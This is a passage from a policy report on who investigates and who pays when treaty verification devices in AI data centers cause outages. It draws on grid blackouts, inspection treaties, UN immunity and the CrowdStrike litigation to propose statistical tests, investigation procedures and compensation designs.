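Real interruptions also aren't independent, which is a bigger problem. One bad server can stop a job repeatedly, so the counts vary more than the formula assumes. If the variance is twice the average, the test needs twice as many interruptions, which means 4.4 years on each side to detect a 5% rise. The statsmodels function *power_poisson_ratio_2indep*, a standard tool for these calculations, has a setting for this extra variation.

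The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Faulty chip computation used to be the top cause of interruptions at Meta, but Salpekar and colleagues report that it fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and isolated malfunctioning chips. New clusters are especially unstable, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), about language models trained on one, notes that they are more likely to contain faulty chips. If interruptions fell by 20% as a cluster stabilized, but monitoring devices added 5% to what remained, the host would record a 16% drop and might never suspect the devices.

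### Comparing two halves of a cluster

Fitting devices to only half the cluster at first would separate their effects from those of most other changes, since a software update or a hot week affects both halves. The parties could pair racks of the same model, age and cooling, and toss a coin to decide which rack in each pair gets the devices. A fault in either half stops a synchronous job running across both, so investigators would assign each interruption to the half containing the failed part.

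Each half has only four interruptions a day, so detecting a 5% rise takes 4.4 years, the same total as the before-and-after test.

A test is much quicker if it counts only the faults that a device could plausibly cause. Network faults caused about 8% of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. If taps raised total interruptions by 5%, and all the extra ones were network faults, network faults would rise by about 60%. A before-and-after test could detect that rise with about three months on each side, and a comparison of two halves could detect it in about six months in total.

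The shortcut depends on engineers classifying faults honestly and correctly. A host that wanted to blame the taps could label doubtful failures as network faults, and a verifier's engineers could label them as other kinds of fault. The people who assign causes should therefore work from records that don't reveal which half a failed part was in.

### Records that can settle a single case

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centers dropped off the American grid at once, and investigators needed records from both the grid and the data centers to explain it. According to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line. Automatic controls then tried repeatedly to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Recorders timed each voltage dip to the millisecond, and none lasted longer than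 66 milliseconds.

NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected the data centers, so the disconnection had to come from the customers' side. The data centers' owners explained that some sites had controls that count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

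A verifier's device could cause an outage in the same way. If a loose connection in an inline meter produced three brief dips in a minute, the host's own controls might disconnect the hall from the grid. The host could then blame the meter and the verifier could blame the controls, and each would be partly right. After a later and larger event of the same kind, an official at PJM, the grid operator for that region, complained that data centers were "disconnecting too early". Investigators would need the host's protection settings as well as the device's logs.

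For power faults, the most useful arrangement is a fault recorder on each side of the device. If a power-line filter short-circuits, only the upstream recorder registers a surge of current. If a server's power supply short-circuits, both do.

An optical tap can help locate a fault. If the host's receiver loses light but the verifier's monitor doesn't, the fault is probably beyond the splitter. If both lose light, the fault is in the splitter or before it. The transceivers' logs of received light and corrected errors help diagnose slower faults. A half-decibel drop in received light on installation day points to the splitter, while a decline over several months suggests dirt or an aging laser.

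Recordings from different instruments can be compared only if the instruments' clocks agree. Even then, when two events happen close together, an instrument may not show which came first. During the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, a measurement showed 435.4 kilovolts on the grid when a power line in Badajoz tripped. But Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reports that because of how the instruments calculated and timestamped values, the trip could already have affected the reading. Investigators couldn't be sure whether high voltage had caused the trip or followed it.

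| Record | Who usually holds it | Why the other party might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Fault recorders on the feeds | Host | The host could edit the file or reset the clock |
| Light and error logs on the links | Host | The host could leave out problems from before the installation |
| Light level at the tap's monitor | Verifier | The verifier could withhold a reading that blames the splitter |
| Coolant flow and temperature | Host | The host calibrates the sensors |
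| Error codes from the chips | Host | A chip that loses power may look like a chip that failed |
| The device and its internal log | Verifier, until the host removes it | The verifier could erase the log, or the host could damage the device |

Many interruptions leave poor evidence of their cause. In the 504-chip cluster, engineers mainly detected failures from numeric error codes that the chips' driver writes to each server's log. These codes identify a fault but not always its origin. About 13% of the failures in ByteDance's three-month count had no clear error. Meta's engineers took several hours to several days to trace a corrupted calculation to a server.

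Automatic recovery can also hide evidence of what caused an outage. During the 54 days covered by *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other interruptions. A host would need software that automatically saves the logs before each restart.

When a fault keeps recurring, an experiment is better evidence than old logs. The host's technicians can swap the suspect tap with one from a healthy link. If the fault moves with the tap, the tap is defective. If it stays, the cause is probably the host's fiber or transceiver. For a link that drops once a day on average, a week without a drop after the swap would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. If the host reports corrupted results, it can repeat the same training steps with the tap bypassed. Salpekar and colleagues describe a training method that produces equivalent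 checkpoints each time, so any difference would indicate a fault.

### How Europe investigated a blackout

The investigation of the Iberian blackout is a useful model for a joint investigation, because the companies that held the evidence were also under suspicion. Two weeks after the blackout, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up the expert panel that EU law requires. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, specialists from the unaffected Austrian and Hungarian operators led the panel. The other members came from regulators and from grid operators, including those of Spain and Portugal. The panel published an account of the facts after five months and its findings on causes after almost eleven.

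The panel investigating the April 2025 Iberian blackout had trouble getting data. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E wrote to the Spanish government that distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share records, citing confidentiality (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). It promised to use the data only for the investigation and asked the minister for help. *Data access on Spanish blackout is lacking, electricity lobby group finds* (Rinaldi, 2025) reports that the lobby group Eurelectric accused grid operators of restricting data and objected that the panel had excluded distributors' associations.

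In the investigation of the 2025 Iberian blackout, several owners of generating plants said they had no fault records, so the panel could not determine why some plants had disconnected, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Investigators of a data center outage would face the same gap if the host had no recorder on a feed.

The panel concluded that several factors combined, including weak voltage control and generators whose protection settings didn't meet requirements. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the panel's final press briefing, leaves liability to the national authorities.

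Both sides then claimed support from the evidence. On the day of the final report, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), announced that the report cleared it and that generators had failed to control voltage properly. Three months later, the head of the large utilities' association still blamed Red Eléctrica, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Two utilities had also paid EPRI, an American research institute, for a separate review, which relied partly on data the utilities supplied.

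Official penalties took longer still. Spain's competition regulator opened nearly 100 proceedings in April 2026 but said these did not attribute the cause of the blackout to the companies (González (2026), *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*). In December, it was still preparing the first fines, for minor infringements (El Español (2026), *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*).

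A data hall is far smaller than a national grid, so investigators could work faster. The legal problem is similar, so an agreement should settle data access and confidentiality before anyone installs a device. Investigators should also answer a narrower question than who was responsible, such as whether the outage would have happened without the device. The answer can still point to more than one cause. In the example of the loose meter, the outage wouldn't have happened if either the meter or the host's dip-counting controls had been absent.

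### A procedure to agree on in advance

Technicians from both parties would first run acceptance tests together. They would measure the light on each link before and after fitting a splitter, and trigger the bypass on every active tap. They would run each inline meter or filter at full load with the other feed switched off, and check the joints with a thermal camera. Both parties would sign the results. If a link lost 0.5 dB at acceptance and 2 dB six months later, they would know something had changed since installation.

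The parties would then record a baseline once the cluster had settled, fit devices to one half, and wait at least a few months before fitting the other. The rollout could halt automatically if interruptions in the equipped half rose by, for example, 50%. Comparing the two halves could detect an increase of that size in about three weeks.

Both parties need logs that neither can rewrite. Each recorder could send the other party a fingerprint of its latest data every minute, as the proposed taps would do with network traffic. For 1,300 recorders, the fingerprints would total about 60 megabytes a day. After an outage, investigators would open only the records from the hours around it and check them against the fingerprints, which would limit how much the host reveals about its work. A fingerprint can't prove that the original reading was right, so the parties should calibrate the recorders together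 during the acceptance tests.

A site with 100,000 chips would have roughly 29 interruptions a day, too many to investigate them all. The parties could examine those in which the failed part was next to a monitoring device, those that lost more than an agreed number of chip-hours, and a random sample of the rest. The deadlines below are illustrative.

| Time after the outage | Step |
|---|---|
| One hour | The host notifies the verifier, and both preserve their logs |
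| One day | They exchange the relevant logs and lock away any device the host removed |
| One week | They publish an agreed timeline to each other, without discussing causes |
| One month | They decide whether the cause was the device, the host's equipment, both or unknown |
| Two months | If they disagree, engineers from an unaffected country decide |

The host and the verifier would each have reasons to want the wrong verdict. A host might blame a tap for its own bad transceiver to win compensation or get the tap removed. A verifier might deny a real defect because admitting it would cast doubt on the same model in every other data center. Comparison with the unmonitored half of the cluster is the best protection against a false accusation. Requiring the verifier to share failure records from all sites is probably the best way to guard against a false denial, because each host sees only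 its own devices.

The usual statistical settings make a missed effect more likely than a false alarm. With the settings above, a harmless device has a 2.5% chance of appearing to raise interruptions, while a device that raises them by 5% has a 20% chance of going undetected. Setting both chances at 10% would be fairer and would require about 5,400 interruptions before installation instead of 6,400.

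Some interruptions will remain unexplained, but they can still be informative as a group. If 13% of interruptions at the 100,000-chip site had no clear cause, there would be about four of these a day, or two in each half of the site. If the monitored half had 50% more of them than the other half, a comparison could detect the difference in about six weeks.

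## Who pays if the monitoring equipment causes an outage?

Unless the agreement says otherwise, the data center's owner would probably bear most of the loss. An international verifier would usually be immune from lawsuits, suppliers' contracts usually exclude lost income, and insurance may not cover an outage that damages nothing. There seems to be no public record of anyone paying a claim for damage caused by arms inspectors' equipment.

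### Who could claim against whom

An outage could involve the verifying body, the state that supplied the devices, their manufacturer, the installer, the host state, the data center's owner and the customers who rent its chips.

| Party | Claims it could bring |
|---|---|
| Data center owner | Lost income and repairs, against the verifying body, the manufacturer, the installer or the host state |
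| Customers | Refunds or credits, against the owner |
| Host state | Breach of the agreement, against the verifying body or the supplying state |
| Verifying body | Damaged devices, against the host state; defects, against the manufacturer |
| Supplying state | Damaged devices, against the host state; defects, against the manufacturer |
| Manufacturer | A share of the damages, against an installer who fitted the device badly |
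| Installer | A share of the damages, against a manufacturer whose device was defective |

The owner loses the most in an outage and has the weakest claims for compensation. It probably has no contract with the manufacturer or installer of the verifier's equipment, and American and English courts generally don't let a company recover lost income from a party it has no contract with if that party's carelessness didn't damage the company's property. If a meter burned a switchboard, the owner could claim for the switchboard and the income lost because of the damage, but if a tap stalled a training run without damaging anything, the owner might get nothing.

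### What the inspection treaties promise

Under the IAEA's model agreement, each party pays its own expenses. The agency reimburses a state or its companies for extraordinary costs that result from a specific request, but only if it agreed in advance. The same rule could apply to data centers. If the verifier asked an owner to shut down a hall of 100,000 chips to inspect a meter, each hour would cost about $530,000 at the rental price used earlier, so the owner would want a written promise of reimbursement first.

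A separate clause covers accidental damage. Except for damage from a nuclear accident, any claim between the state and the agency over damage from inspections "shall be settled in accordance with international law". East Germany's agreement with the agency, printed in *Gesetzblatt Teil II Nr. 17* (1972), the country's law gazette, has the same clause. If negotiation fails, either party can take most disputes to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Only the state and the agency can use this procedure, so a company would have to persuade its government to bring the claim.

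Chemical weapons inspectors work under similar terms. The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Production Facilities* (1999) allows the organization, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, to install its own instruments at a site. It too settles damage claims under international law. The state pays for the inspectors' transport, meals and workspace. The state may also refuse a step that could endanger the plant, as long as it explains why and offers an alternative. The Convention is more protective of the organization when secrets leak, exempting it from liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality.

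Compensation under international law is mostly for broken obligations. In 2011, the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts legal rules for states, finished its articles on the responsibility of international organizations. Under these articles, which are not a binding treaty, an organization that breaches an obligation owes full reparation, including any lost profits the injured party can establish. The amount is reduced if the injured party contributed to the damage. The organization's member states are not automatically liable for what it owes.

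If a tap fails despite proper maintenance, there may be no breach, even though the lost hours cost the owner just as much as they would after a breach. An AI agreement could narrow this gap by listing specific breaches, such as an unapproved firmware update or a missed repair deadline.

Governments have also tried to rule out payment altogether. The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In a 1994 statement reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), the United States declared that the treaty's liability article doesn't oblige the observing country to pay for damage its aircraft causes. The United States was thinking about its own aircraft as well as other countries', and a government that expected to be both host and verifier under an AI agreement might reason the same way.

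### Immunity and the cholera case

A cholera epidemic that began in Haiti in October 2010 tested whether victims can make an international body pay. Studies cited in *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* identified a UN peacekeeping base as the most likely source. Victims alleged that the UN had failed to screen peacekeepers it sent from Nepal, where cholera was spreading, and that sewage from their base had reached Haiti's main river.

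The victims lost in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity from every kind of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and also requires it to provide some other way to settle private claims. The victims argued that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide one. The court disagreed because the convention makes an express waiver the only exception and contains no words, such as "on condition that", tying immunity to the settlement requirement. The UN never appeared in court, but the American government argued in its favor.

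Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) reports that Philip Alston, a UN special rapporteur, called the UN's position "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible and politically self-defeating". The blog's author thought Alston was wrong about the law but agreed that the UN should now offer victims some remedy. Other victims also lost in *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, where they argued that the UN had waived its immunity years earlier by accepting liability for some of the damage its peacekeepers cause.

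A data center owner would face the same obstacle if the verifying body had immunity like the UN's. The court's reasoning suggests that the drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by stating explicitly that the body keeps its immunity only while it runs a working claims process.

### When the host state pays first

Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a company harmed by OPCW inspectors can also sue the United States, which may not plead sovereign immunity. If the company claims that the inspectors took its property, it must give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy.

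The government then tries to recover what it paid. It can sue a foreign country that directed an inspector's harmful act and refuses to reimburse it. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years, including a ban on loans from American banks, on any foreign inspector whose acts made it liable. It may lift the sanctions after full repayment. Under the same rules, a technician monitoring a data center who tripped the wrong breaker could face a decade of sanctions. That risk would make the verifier's staff careful, but it might also make them hard to hire.

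The law covers harm from what inspectors and officials do or fail to do. It might not cover harm from a capacitor that fails inside a sealed filter through no one's carelessness. A version for data centers should therefore also cover harm from equipment failures.

Australia seems to have made the opposite choice. Its chemical weapons law has a section titled "Australia not liable for acts or omissions of Organization etc." (Australian Government, 1994). A company with data centers in both countries could have a good claim for an outage in one and no claim for an identical outage in the other.

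### A liability dispute that delayed the work

Russia and the United States argued for years about who would pay for accidents in American-funded projects to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. A 1992 agreement placed nearly all the liability on Russia. The United States wanted the same terms in other agreements, and in 2003 it declined to renew a plutonium research agreement that lacked them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses*. A government source told Arms Control Today that Russia had to accept running its plants "without a loophole to sue the U.S. for building the facilities".

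Arms Control Today reported that Russian officials complained the 1992 terms would excuse even deliberate damage, and that an American official dismissed this as a Russian interpretation. Russia nevertheless extended the terms in June 2006. That September, the two governments signed a separate liability protocol for disposing of 34 metric tons of weapons plutonium in each country, according to the State Department's *Signing of U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Liability Protocol* (2006). European countries had avoided part of this problem in their own nuclear projects in northwest Russia by negotiating a protocol on claims alongside the main agreement, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision*.

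Russia accepted lopsided terms in exchange for aid. A data center owner would receive no aid, so a verifier that demanded the same protection would probably meet more resistance. The three-year delay is also a reason to settle who is liable before the devices are ready to ship.

### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike is the closest example of a large claim over software meant to protect its users. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta canceled about 7,000 flights in five days, and it says it lost more than $500 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

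Contracts are the first obstacle for a claimant like Delta. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted in the trade magazine Security Management, said that most cybersecurity vendors exclude or cap such damages, so a customer can win in court and still collect very little. Cloud contracts commonly exclude lost profits, cap total damages at roughly what the customer paid over the past year, and offer credits against future bills when service falls short.

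Delta accused CrowdStrike of gross negligence and of trespassing on its computers, partly because Delta had not agreed to that particular update. CrowdStrike replied that its subscription contract allowed it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage*. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue much of the case, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as less favorable to Delta and suggests that the contract would limit any damages. Reports also differ on whether the fraud claim survived.

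CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of outside help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. United Airlines canceled only about 1,500 flights after the same update. A verifier would make the same argument if a data center took six hours to recover from a fault that a better-prepared site fixed in two.

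In June 2026, almost two years after the outage, Delta and CrowdStrike were still suing each other. Passengers had sued both companies. One passenger asked the US Supreme Court in September to hear his case against CrowdStrike, according to Curley (2026), *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*. CrowdStrike defeated a suit by its own shareholders. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives the cost to affected companies as $5.4 billion, or roughly $640 for each computer that crashed.

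The trespass claim would be harder to make against a treaty device, because the host state would have consented to its installation. If the agreement required the owner's approval for each firmware version, the claim would again be available against a verifier that installed one without approval.

### What insurance would cover

Business-interruption insurance replaces income that a company loses when it can't operate. Under an ordinary property policy, the loss must result from physical damage, so the policy would cover an outage caused by a burned busway but probably not one caused by a frozen warden. Cyber policies can cover outages without physical damage, but many start paying only after eight to twelve hours, so they wouldn't cover a six-hour outage.

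Insurers also commonly exclude losses from war and from government orders. If a foreign government's device stopped the data center because of a suspected violation, the insurer could argue that a government had ordered the stop. If a hacker working for another state used the device to cause the outage, an exclusion for state-backed cyber attacks might apply. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude the most severe of these attacks.

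In 2017, NotPetya, malware that several governments attributed to Russia's military, damaged computers at the drug maker Merck. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, interpreting the exclusion as limited to military action, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024. The ruling interprets old wording under one state's law, so it would offer little protection to a data center owner whose policy specifically excluded treaty devices.

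According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, the insurer argues that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full. A data center's insurer could make the same argument if the center received a treaty payment. The agreement and the policy should therefore state which one pays first. The owner should also get the insurer to name the monitoring devices as covered equipment before anyone installs them.

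### Five ways to share the cost

A good compensation scheme would give the host little to gain from a false or inflated claim while still making a careless verifier pay for the damage it causes. The existing rules mostly achieve the first goal, because they provide so little compensation.

| Design | Host's incentive to exaggerate | Verifier's incentive to take care |
|---|---|---|
| Each side bears its own losses | Low, though blaming a device might get it removed | Weak, apart from its reputation |
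| Compensation fund | High, because other countries pay most of the claim | Weak if contributions are fixed, stronger if they rise with faults |
| Capped no-fault payments | High for the cause, low for the size of the loss | Strong up to the cap, none beyond it |
| Credits of computing time | High if the agreement limits computing | Strong, because a rival gains computing |
| Claims commission | High, but the host has to prove its claim | Moderate, because payment may take years |

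Treaties on nuclear accidents are a partial model for an AI compensation fund. Suttenberg (2016) explains that they aim to settle the rules before an accident happens and to pay victims in every affected country efficiently. But the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* leaves compensation for economic loss to the law of the court that hears the case. An AI fund would have to state that losses from idle chips count as damage, since they would make up most of the claims.

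A six-hour stop at a site with 100,000 chips costs about $3.2 million at the rental price used earlier. If a fund covered 50 such sites and each had one such stop every two years, claims would average about $79 million a year. A firmware fault that stopped all 50 sites on the same day would cost twice that, so the fund would need large reserves. A verifier that contributed a tenth of the fund would save only ten cents for every dollar of damage it prevented.

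Under a no-fault scheme, the verifier would pay a fixed price for each lost chip-hour once investigators agreed that its device had caused the outage. Nobody would have to prove negligence, and the loss would be measured from logs, which would avoid much of the kind of argument Delta and CrowdStrike have had. The price should be somewhat below the rental price, so that the owner always prefers working chips to compensation. The verifier shouldn't have to pay for chips that were idle before the outage, which its power readings could identify.

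An owner could still cause an outage itself and blame the device to collect compensation. If investigators catch one false claim in four, a cheating owner is compensated three times for every penalty it pays, so the penalty must be more than three times the compensation to make cheating unprofitable.

This design also gives the verifier a reason to buy reliable devices. In the earlier example of 16,000 chips and 10,000 devices, the less reliable devices cost about $750,000 a month more than the reliable ones. A verifier that paid 80% of this would save about $600,000 a month by choosing the reliable ones, so it could justify paying up to about $60 a month more for each device.

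If an agreement limited how much computing a host could use for training, the verifier could compensate the host for an outage with a computing credit, raising the limit by the amount lost. A six-hour outage on 100,000 chips would lose 600,000 chip-hours, about 3% of what Meta used in 54 days of training Llama 3. A site that already runs at full capacity couldn't use the credit. A host with spare chips might value the extra allowance more than money, which would give it a strong reason to invent outages, so I expect most verifiers would refuse to offer credits.

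**Claims commissions.** The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a commission to handle breaches of confidentiality that involve both a member state and the organization that administers the treaty. A similar commission for data centers could consider factors that a fixed formula leaves out, such as whether the owner took too long to recover from the outage. It would suit rare and expensive cases, like a fire that destroys a data hall, but would be too slow for a site with several small claims a month.

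### One outage under two designs

Suppose a firmware fault in the verifier's active taps halts a synchronous job on 100,000 chips, and technicians need six hours to bypass the taps. The owner rents the chips to one customer, who doesn't pay for the lost hours. At $5.27 per chip-hour, the owner loses about $3.2 million. The verifier spends $100,000 on replacement taps.

In the first design, each side bears its own losses. In the second, the verifier makes no-fault payments. It pays nothing for the first 100,000 chip-hours lost at a site each year, then 80% of the rental price for further losses, up to $20 million a year. For 500,000 chip-hours beyond the first 100,000, at a rental price of $5.27 per chip-hour, the payment is 500,000 × $5.27 × 0.8, or about $2.1 million.

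| | Each side bears its own losses | Capped no-fault payments |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss | $3.2 million | $1.1 million |
| Verifier's cost | $0.1 million | $2.2 million |
| Owner's saving if the repair takes an hour less | $530,000 | $105,000 |
| Verifier's saving if the repair takes an hour less | Nothing | $420,000 |
| Owner's gain from falsely blaming the taps | No payment | $2.1 million |

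The no-fault design gives the verifier a reason to keep a technician nearby, while the owner still has some reason to help. The annual allowance, equal to one hour for the whole site, excludes trivial claims, but many short stops can together exceed it. The cap would cover about eight outages of this size in a year. A commission could hear claims above the cap, so a verifier that had reached it could still have to pay for further outages.

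Neither design covers what the owner might owe its customer. Six lost hours would reduce the chips' availability for the month to about 99.2%. If the rental contract promised a credit of 10% of the monthly bill whenever availability fell below 99.9%, the owner would owe $38 million on a monthly bill of about $385 million, or 12 times the value of the lost hours. The owner should change such a contract before the devices arrive, for instance by limiting the credit for outages caused by treaty equipment to the price of the lost time.

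Immunity could still keep the owner from collecting the $2.1 million. A deposit would provide prompt payment without long lawsuits, which the IAEA gives as an aim of nuclear liability rules. The verifier would place $20 million per site with a neutral bank before installation, and the bank would pay the owner once investigators found that the device caused the outage. If the investigators still disagreed after the two months allowed in the earlier procedure, the bank could pay half, and the owner would return it if the engineers from an unaffected country later found that the device was not the cause.
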